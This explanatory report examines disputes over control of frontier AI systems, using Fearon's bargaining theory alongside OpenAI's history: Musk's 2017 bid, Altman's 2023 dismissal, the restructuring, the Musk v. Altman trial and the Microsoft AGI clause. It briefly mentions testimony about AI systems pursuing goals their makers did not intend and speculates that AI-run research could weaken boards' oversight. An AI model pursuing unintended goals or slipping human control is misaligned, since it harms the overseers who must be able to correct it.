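# Conflict over control of a frontier AI system and how such disputes could be resolved

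## What control of an AI system consists of and why disputes over it are hard to settle

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the power to decide who builds it, who may use it and for what, who gets a copy, and when it stops running. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the most capable systems. Founders, directors, investors, staff and business partners have fought over control within and between these companies. In 2026 the United States government also claimed part of that control, and rival states may yet fight over it.

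A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the computers that run it. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, summarizing case law and answering chemistry questions. Its developer starts with a program containing many adjustable numbers and trains it on an enormous amount of text and other data, using thousands of specialized chips. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, are stored in computer files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

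Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also require the system to be highly autonomous, and they judge it by its performance at "most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for that volume, considers such wording a placeholder because nobody can describe in advance what such a system would do.

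The definition of AGI is disputed. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with those early models because they were general. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for decades, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading.

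In November, Anthropic announced a model that had already solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But when Hong gave six leading models ordinary tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

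### Seven powers and their holders

Control of an AI system includes at least seven powers: to train it, run it, modify it, share it, restrict its use, shut it down and take the revenue. Different people usually hold different powers.

Training an AI model takes money, chips and skilled staff. Executives decide what to train, but the board of directors can replace them, investors can refuse further funding, and cloud providers can refuse to rent out the computers in their data centers. Running a finished model takes only chips and the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Developers often rent the chips, so both the developer and the cloud provider can physically switch the model off.

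In practice, the engineers who can access the weights hold the power to modify a model, because further training can change what it does and strip out its safeguards. A developer can share a model by selling its answers over the internet while keeping the weights, by licensing the weights to a partner, or by publishing them for anyone to download, which is known as releasing open weights. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 report by Fried for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a count of at least seven Chinese developers that publish powerful systems this way. Publication is irreversible, so a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its ability to restrict the model or shut it down later.

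Limits on how an AI system may be used usually start with the developer's terms of use. According to Fried, Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon barred fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon came to object to a supplier setting such limits at all. Governments can also restrict use by order. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models. The developer, the cloud provider and the government can each force a shutdown, but only of the copies they have power over. Revenue goes to the company, then to its shareholders and any partner whose contract grants it a share.

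Different people often hold the formal right to control an AI system and the practical ability to do so. A board may have the right to dismiss a chief executive but no way to keep the engineers who would leave with that executive. Contracts also leave gaps, so somebody must hold the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract does not cover.

### Ways to end a dispute

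Parties to AI disputes, and the governments that tried to share out atomic energy in the 1940s, have used or proposed eight main procedures for settling their disputes.

| Procedure | Who decides | What makes the result binding |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of a board or of shareholders | The majority, under the company's charter | Company law, provided that the staff and partners whom the company needs stay on |
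| Contract | The parties, in advance | Courts that award damages or order performance |
| Expert panel | Outsiders whom the parties name | An earlier promise, normally in a contract, to accept the finding |
| Court ruling | A judge or jury | The state's power to fine, seize assets and punish contempt |
| Government order | Officials acting under a statute | Penalties and lost contracts, unless a court or legislature overturns the order |
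| Negotiation | The parties, as they go | Nothing, until they write a contract or for as long as both gain from the deal |
| Voluntary pledge among companies | Each company for itself | Reputation; antitrust law may forbid anything firmer |
| Treaty with a governing council | Member states, under a voting rule | Verification, and what other members would do to a violator |

Most ways of settling disputes rely on a state to enforce the outcome. A company that loses in court pays because officials can seize its accounts if it doesn't. When the state is a party to the dispute, its own courts can sometimes restrain it, though slowly. No court can compel two major powers to obey, so they keep a deal only if keeping it serves them better than breaking it.

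### Why parties fight over something they could divide

Even with a strong enforcer, parties may fail to settle. People with good lawyers and access to courts still fight ruinous lawsuits. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory the war would produce, saving soldiers and money. He showed that, under broad conditions, a settlement exists that both sides prefer to the gamble of war. The usual explanation for war, that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, therefore does not explain why they fail to settle.

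The argument also applies to companies. A fight can be a lawsuit, a walkout of key staff, an export ban or a cyberattack. Fearon notes that his analysis parallels work by legal economists on why litigants go to trial instead of settling.

Suppose the whole prize is worth 1. A would win a fight with probability *p*, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from fighting, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Any deal that gives A more than *p* − *a* is better for A than fighting, and any deal that gives A less than *p* + *b* is better for B than fighting. The divisions between those two points form the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total loss from fighting.

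Suppose that control of a frontier system is worth 100, that A would win a fight over it with probability 0.6, and that each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from a fight. B expects 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25, so B will let A have at most 75. Any division that gives A between 45 and 75 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would. They still have to agree on a division within that range, and the 30 points between its ends give each side good reason to bargain for a larger share.

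The result assumes that a true probability of victory exists, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the stakes as finely as they like. Fearon then identified three things that could keep rational parties from reaching a deal in the range.

**Private information** can leave no division that both sides would accept. Suppose A still puts its chances at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.75 because it has an unreleased model that A has never seen. B now expects 60 from a fight and A still expects 45, so no division of 100 satisfies both. With these costs, this happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.3.

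The two sides could share what they know about their chances, but each has a reason to bluff. Fearon recounts that in July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written to London that there was certain to be "some blustering" from the Russians. Honesty can also weaken a side's position. Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought victory over Japan almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that might have helped the Russians prepare.

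Bargaining can also fail when both sides agree on the odds but A does not know how much a fight would hurt B. Suppose the harm to B is either 5 or 15, and A can make one final demand. B will accept a demand for 65 in either case, because it expects at most 35 from fighting. B will accept a demand for 75 only if the harm is 15. If A thinks the chance of that is more than two-thirds, the larger demand gives A more on average, so A will knowingly accept some risk of a fight.

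**Commitment problems** can prevent a deal even when both sides have complete information, because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. In the numerical example, suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A now needs at least 65 to hold off and B needs at least 40, which together exceed the 100 available. Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often rules out every deal. He thought it more often narrows the range of acceptable deals and makes bluffing more dangerous. An expected shift in power can also prevent a deal, because the side about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to reopen it.

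The version that matters most for AI arises when the disputed asset would itself strengthen whoever holds it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, in part because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides clearly wished to avoid. Fearon argued that this mechanism produces war only if the parties cannot transfer the asset in small parts, so that even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes each side's odds of winning.

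A dispute can be hard to settle because the stakes are indivisible, as when two princes claim the Spanish throne. Fearon found this the least convincing cause of war, because parties can usually add money or another issue to the deal, take turns, or draw lots (Mafia families apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery). *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery that gives A the whole system with probability 0.6, and otherwise gives it to B, is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 15 more for each than a fight. But if B loses the draw, it holds nothing and a fight is still worth 25 to it, so only an outside enforcer can make it accept the result.

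The argument so far treats each party as a single decision-maker. Fearon deliberately set aside leaders who benefit from a fight while others suffer the harm, though he did not deny that they matter. This simplification is a serious limitation for an AI company, because its executives, staff and investors may want quite different things.

### What is different about AI

Weights are a worse case than the Finnish islands because a party that receives a copy gets full use of the model at once, and nobody can be sure later that it has deleted every file. Fearon's condition about small slices fails badly because half a set of weights is useless. If two partners only want to use the system, copying lets each have all of it at little extra cost, but conflict arises when one wants the other to go without it.

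Secrecy worsens the problem of private information. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the proposed proof to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model it had just released. A rival that judged OpenAI by its products would have underestimated it. Inspection is a poor remedy if Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are right that it would expose military and commercial secrets. Inspectors in a nuclear power plant learn little about the rest of a country's army, but inspectors of an AI model would need to see its algorithms, training data and planned uses. Vaynman and Volpe expect progress toward AGI to stay fairly visible because companies want customers to hear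 of it, though the Navier–Stokes episode suggests that the company chooses when outsiders learn of it.

AI also changes quickly compared with the procedures meant to settle disputes. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity, and that Google had drawn close to the leaders again after months further behind. A division of control based on who is ahead today may no longer make sense by the time a court hears the case. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's scheme to this race and attributes most of the danger to commitment problems. Fearon himself is less alarmed. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI still could not safely invade one with nuclear weapons, so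 even a large technical lead would not necessarily let it dictate terms. If he is right, quick changes in the ranking of models upset bargains between companies more than bargains between nuclear states.

Disputes can also arise over thresholds, because a contract or treaty may take effect when AGI arrives and somebody must then decide whether it has. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra but conceded that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman added that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. The AGI Society points out that no generally accepted test exists. Even a numerical threshold would be open to dispute, because scores can depend on the software used in the test. On one benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with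 the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

Revenue and access are easier to bargain over because both can be divided finely. A party that wants money can give up the right to decide and take its 45 points in money, but a party that believes the system is too dangerous to run will not accept a share of the sales instead. Anthropic divides access by offering one underlying model as Fable, which is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos, which is available to organizations that apply and pass verification. A developer that keeps the weights can grant access by user, purpose or month, and can withdraw it, which comes much closer to the small slices that Fearon's condition requires.

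The ability to withdraw access is also what the weaker party fears. Fried reports that after the American order of June 2026, a French government advisory council described the loss of Anthropic's models as the arrival of the "kill switch" it had been warned about. Withdrawing access from only some users also proved harder in practice than on paper. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

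## The fight for OpenAI among its founders, board, staff and investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its eleven founders included Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; the engineer Greg Brockman; and the AI scientist Ilya Sutskever. They meant it as a counterweight to Google, whose DeepMind laboratory then led the field. Since then its founders, directors, staff and investors, two state governments and a federal jury have helped decide who controls it.

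### Musk's bid for control in 2017 and 2018

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would require far more money than donors would give. Sutskever wrote to Musk that July that the hardware might cost almost $10 billion. OpenAI then had 55 employees and, according to Brockman's notes, Musk supplied about 70% of its cash. The founders agreed that the next step should be some kind of for-profit company, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its lawsuit with Musk. OpenAI is a party to the dispute and chose which emails to publish, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the central ones from the court file.

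The founders could not agree on who would run the company. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk first asked for 90% of the shares and later lowered his demand, though never below a majority (Arab News, *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*). Musk also wanted to be chief executive. In September 2017 he proposed a board on which his shares would entitle him to appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, because new investors and independent directors would bring the board to 12 or 16 members and cut his share of the votes to about a quarter.

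Musk's own voting rule undercut that promise. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked it. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, for as long as they liked. Musk thought this did not matter because, in his experience, sensible directors almost never split over a single vote.

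Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts", that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they expected him to keep control as AGI came closer, even if he did not intend to now. This is a clear example of the commitment problem, because Musk was promising to give up power at a time when he would be strong enough to keep it. He had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. They also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him.

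A contract could have set a date or event that would end Musk's control, but Altman testified that Musk would not commit to one in writing. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) also reports Altman's account of a "hair-raising" conversation in which the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said Musk had not thought about the question before. Altman was Musk's opponent in the case and was recalling a conversation from nine years earlier. Musk, by contrast, portrayed himself to the same court as a leading advocate of AI safety facing a company consumed by profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

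Musk replied to Sutskever's email nine minutes later. He wrote that the talks were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. He too feared a broken promise, and said that without that commitment he was a fool paying for their start-up. In October he sent his terms through Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI. The terms were two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a non-solicitation agreement. The others never accepted them.

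Brockman's private notes from that November became the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. He wrote that converting OpenAI into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the surrounding lines and argues that Brockman was explaining why he could not honestly accept Musk's terms. The longer extract supports that reading, but it also shows that Brockman foresaw "a very nasty fight" and expected Musk to complain, correctly, that the others had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company.

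The others considered removing Musk from the board and decided against it. In January 2018 he proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. They declined, and he resigned as co-chair the next month. Two months later OpenAI published a charter that put its duty to humanity first and promised to help a rival that came close to AGI before it did. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit's board, and Microsoft later invested $13 billion. Musk's exit had ended the quarrel over who was in charge, but left open what the founders owed one another, and owed Musk as a donor, if the nonprofit became the owner of a very large business.

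### The dismissal and return of Altman

OpenAI's structure was supposed to keep investors from controlling it. Investors and staff could hold stakes in the subsidiary, but the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three members had left during 2023, leaving six: Altman, Brockman as chair, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Dismissing the chief executive took four votes, which came from Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

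Sutskever had approached Toner with his concerns, then compiled about 70 pages of messages and documents at the board's request. His memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner testified in 2026 that the directors acted because of a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause.

Around noon on Friday, 17 November 2023, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. They had given Microsoft almost no notice. They said publicly that they dismissed him because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but they gave no example. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day, as did three senior researchers.

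On Saturday investors began to press for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of existing shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal at risk. The directors agreed in principle to resign and take Altman back, but missed the deadline.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati planned to rehire them both, but that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. The board had also approached the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, about a merger, and he had refused. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and Microsoft assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them.

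By the end of Monday, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides announced a deal late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday, 22 November, Altman was back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers became the third member. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation of his conduct.

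Those last two terms were the board's only gains, and neither lasted long. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that Altman's behavior "did not mandate removal", and Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI released no written report of the investigation.

### Why the lawful authority lost

Nobody went to court to dispute the board's right to dismiss Altman, but that right gave the board less power than it appeared to, because it covered his job and not the things that made OpenAI valuable. The staff could leave at will, and California does not enforce clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor. Microsoft supplied the computers and already had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology, so the same people could have resumed much of the same work at Microsoft.

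Employees who resign en masse usually lose a great deal, which makes the threat hard to believe. Microsoft's offer removed most of that loss. The staff then stood to lose little from a fight, while the board stood to lose the entire company, so nearly every deal that both would accept had Altman in charge. The directors could still have held out and kept full legal control, but if everyone who threatened to resign had left, OpenAI would have had only 25 employees.

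Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, since they hoped to sell shares in a planned sale that was now at risk. Toner later said that many of them feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Once most of their colleagues had signed, employees who stayed loyal to the board faced being left at an empty company. The letter is therefore poor evidence about whether Altman had been honest with the directors, but it clearly shows that the employees could close OpenAI down by leaving.

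The board made its position worse by explaining so little. Employees who knew Altman had no way to check the accusation against him. Toner gave a fuller account only in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman to the board and supplied screenshots.

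Altman rejects this, and on the stand he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The investigation had cleared him to stay, but no report was published, so outsiders cannot tell what it examined. Shear, whom the board had picked, denied that disagreements had led to the dismissal.

Two of the witnesses most critical of Altman had nevertheless wanted him back. Sutskever testified that he signed the staff letter to try to save the company from destruction. Murati testified that Altman had sown distrust among senior leaders, but that she wanted him to continue as chief executive at a time when OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (as summarised in AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*). Neither had decided that the accusations were wrong, but both had considered the harm that enforcing the board's decision would do to the company.

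In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the ability to leave would count for little once the company was on track to AGI. That ability decided the outcome in 2023, but their argument may still prove right. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI for a growing share of their own research, and a company whose models can do most of its work will have less to fear from a walkout. A board that tried to dismiss its chief executive at that stage would have to contend with whoever could log in to the system, rather than with staff threatening to leave.

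### The restructuring and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares and given up control, including the power that the board had tried to use a year earlier.

Musk had already asked a federal court to block the conversion. In February 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called it a "stretch" to claim that he would suffer irreparable harm without an immediate order, but she was willing to let a jury hear the case (Fortune (2025)). Musk also made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, which the company turned down. Altman suggested that Musk was only trying to slow a competitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI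 Chat With Musk* (2026).

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more leverage than Musk. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and each state's attorney general is responsible for protecting charitable property. Either could have sued to stop the conversion, and few investors would put billions into a company whose ownership a state was contesting. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the business would still become a public benefit corporation.

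OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company and Microsoft 27%, which left 47% for employees and other investors. OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion in January 2026, and by the trial that May its lawyers put it at roughly $200 billion. Other shareholders could normally outvote a holder of 26%, but the foundation has control through a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

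Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, included that right and several others in a statement that she would not object to the deal. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, signed a similar memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings as an observer. Within a year the foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice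 of major changes in its governance.

Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, so when the foundation supervises the company, they are largely supervising themselves. The requirement of two separate directors reflects this weakness. The conditions also don't stop staff from leaving if the foundation removes someone they want to keep, and that possibility defeated the board in 2023.

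The committee's power to halt a release may prove easier to use than the power to dismiss a leader. A halt delays one product, while a dismissal can force hundreds of people to choose between two leaders over a weekend. A threat to resign over a few months' delay is also much less believable than a threat to follow a popular founder out of the company.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of his claims before trial, and he dropped his fraud claims two days before jury selection. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and whoever holds the property must use it for that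 purpose. Musk argued that his donations of about $38 million had created such a trust, and that Altman and Brockman had broken it by moving OpenAI's staff and technology into a business in which Brockman's stake alone had grown to about $30 billion.

Musk's evidence went back to 2015, when Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. The defendants answered that these messages were too vague to create a trust, that OpenAI had spent the donations years earlier, and that Musk had been content with a for-profit company in 2017 as long as he controlled it. The court had to work from old text messages because no signed agreement covered what would happen if the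 nonprofit needed billions of dollars. A short written agreement on that subject in 2015 might have prevented the lawsuit or at least shortened it.

Musk asked for about $134 billion to be paid to OpenAI's charity, not to himself. He also asked for Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure. The judge left remedies to a second phase, to be held only if Musk won the first. The jury's role was advisory because the judge would make the final decision.

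Musk's lawyers also wanted the jury to hear why control of AGI matters so much. Their only expert witness on the technology was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the judge ruled that he could not discuss human extinction. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo protested, while the jury was absent, that everyone could die because of AI. The judge replied that plenty of people would not want humanity's future in Musk's hands either, and that it did not matter because the court would not get into those issues. She also refused to let the lawyers answer the jurors' own questions about AI safety, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Russell did tell the jury about cybersecurity threats, systems that pursue goals their makers did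 not intend, and a winner-take-all race to AGI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* points out that none of this showed that OpenAI had broken a particular founding promise.

The judge's position was legally sound, because whether a gift in 2016 came with a condition does not depend on how dangerous AI will be in 2030. Still, both sides had said for years that they were fighting because no one person could be trusted with AGI, so it was odd that nobody asked the jury to consider who could be trusted with it.

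On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to The American Bazaar, the cut-off dates for the three counts were 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two were three and two years before Musk filed the federal suit, and the third was three years before he added Microsoft to it. Musk said he had recognized the breach only in late 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. The jury accepted OpenAI's argument that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates. Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the jury's finding, saying that substantial evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims.

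The verdict form printed by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it. They also did not decide the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defense that Musk's own misconduct barred him from relief because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which had not ruled by early December. If he wins the appeal, there will probably be more litigation in Oakland over the questions the jury did not answer.

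Musk is also fighting OpenAI in a separate lawsuit that does not rest on charity claims. His companies X and SpaceXAI accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Apple settled in September on undisclosed terms. A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the claim against OpenAI in March 2027.

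### What a court and a charity regulator can each settle

Of all the procedures in this history, only the court case made people testify under oath and hand over their papers. Musk's lawsuit brought Brockman's notes and Sutskever's testimony about his memo to the public, whereas the 2024 investigation had ended without a written report. A court can also give a final answer to a narrow question about the past, such as whether a donor sued in time.

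Musk's lawsuit was a poor way to decide who should control OpenAI. The verdict came more than eight years after he left, and by then OpenAI had grown from a laboratory of 55 people into a company worth $852 billion. Had Musk won, the judge could have ordered Altman off the board, and the threat of punishment for contempt would have kept him off it. But American courts do not order employees to keep working for someone, so she could not have stopped the engineers from leaving with him, as they had threatened to do in 2023.

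The attorneys general had the advantage of acting before the restructuring was complete, while OpenAI still needed something from them. They did not have to prove that anyone had broken a promise made in 2015, and they could bargain over future rules, including who may halt a release. They can sue if OpenAI ignores those rules. However, they negotiated in private, so the public saw the result but no record like the one the trial produced.

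The attorneys general get their authority from charity law, which also limits it. They can insist that the foundation keep the power to appoint directors, but they have no mandate to decide whether a model is safe enough to run, or to limit what Microsoft does under its own contract. They had a say in OpenAI only because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, as a business, so it holds no charitable property for an attorney general to protect.

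## The contract clause that set in advance who would hold AGI

The attorneys general had no power over Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which stated plainly who would hold AGI. From 2019 Microsoft had a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, but the licence did not cover AGI, which OpenAI would keep. The two companies rewrote the clause as more money became involved and dropped it on 27 April 2026, without OpenAI ever having invoked it.

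### A licence to everything except AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary in July 2019. To pay for computing without becoming a product company, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts with that phrase. The 36-page contract became public only as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter uses almost the same words.

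OpenAI's description of its structure gave the nonprofit's board the final say on when a system met that definition, as CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* reported. OpenAI could therefore raise money on its early models and still promise that AGI would serve humanity rather than shareholders.

Microsoft gave up little that it valued at the time. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found that in early 2018 the head of Microsoft's AI research told colleagues he had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. In 2019 the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected most of the money to come from selling computing to OpenAI, not from a share of its profits. Nadella confirmed to the jury in 2026 that the first agreements gave Microsoft no interest in the technology after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

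### What the clause left open

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything. Even when both parties can see that something has happened, they may be unable to prove it to a judge. For example, a restaurant and its supplier may both know that the fish has got worse, but a promise to deliver "good fish" is hard to enforce.

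In papers from 1986 and 1990, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of ownership on this fact. Whoever may decide what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation holds the residual control rights. For example, a lease may allow the tenant to paint the walls and keep a cat. If it doesn't mention solar panels, the landlord decides whether to install them, because the landlord owns the house.

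These rights affect what people do before any dispute. Suppose Microsoft spends $10 billion on supercomputers designed for OpenAI. Afterwards, OpenAI can use any gap in the contract to demand better terms, since the machines are worth less to other customers. Economists call this hold-up. An investor who expects hold-up will invest less or insist on holding the residual rights. Under the theory, those rights should usually go to the party whose investment matters most to the joint project. That is little help here, because the project needed both OpenAI's research and Microsoft's computers.

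The AGI clause gave AGI to OpenAI outright but defined it ambiguously. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and it might or might not include physical work. The contract set no test for AGI and left the decision to the board of OpenAI, one of the two parties. The right to declare AGI was thus the residual control right, and it became more valuable as Microsoft invested more.

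In an early argument over the wording, Musk alleged that OpenAI had already reached AGI. His complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, cited Microsoft's own scientists, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. No court has had to interpret the definition. At the 2026 trial, the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information, a technology news site.

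### The profit test

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to Quartz. The 2023 investment came with a new agreement. The Information reported in December 2024, as quoted by Willison, that under this agreement AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

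The figure makes sense as a remedy for hold-up. Any profit above the cap on investors' returns went to the nonprofit. Because the trigger was set at the cap, OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until it could pay Microsoft in full. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the trigger was years away. In testimony played to the jury in 2026, a Microsoft executive put the company's total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion.

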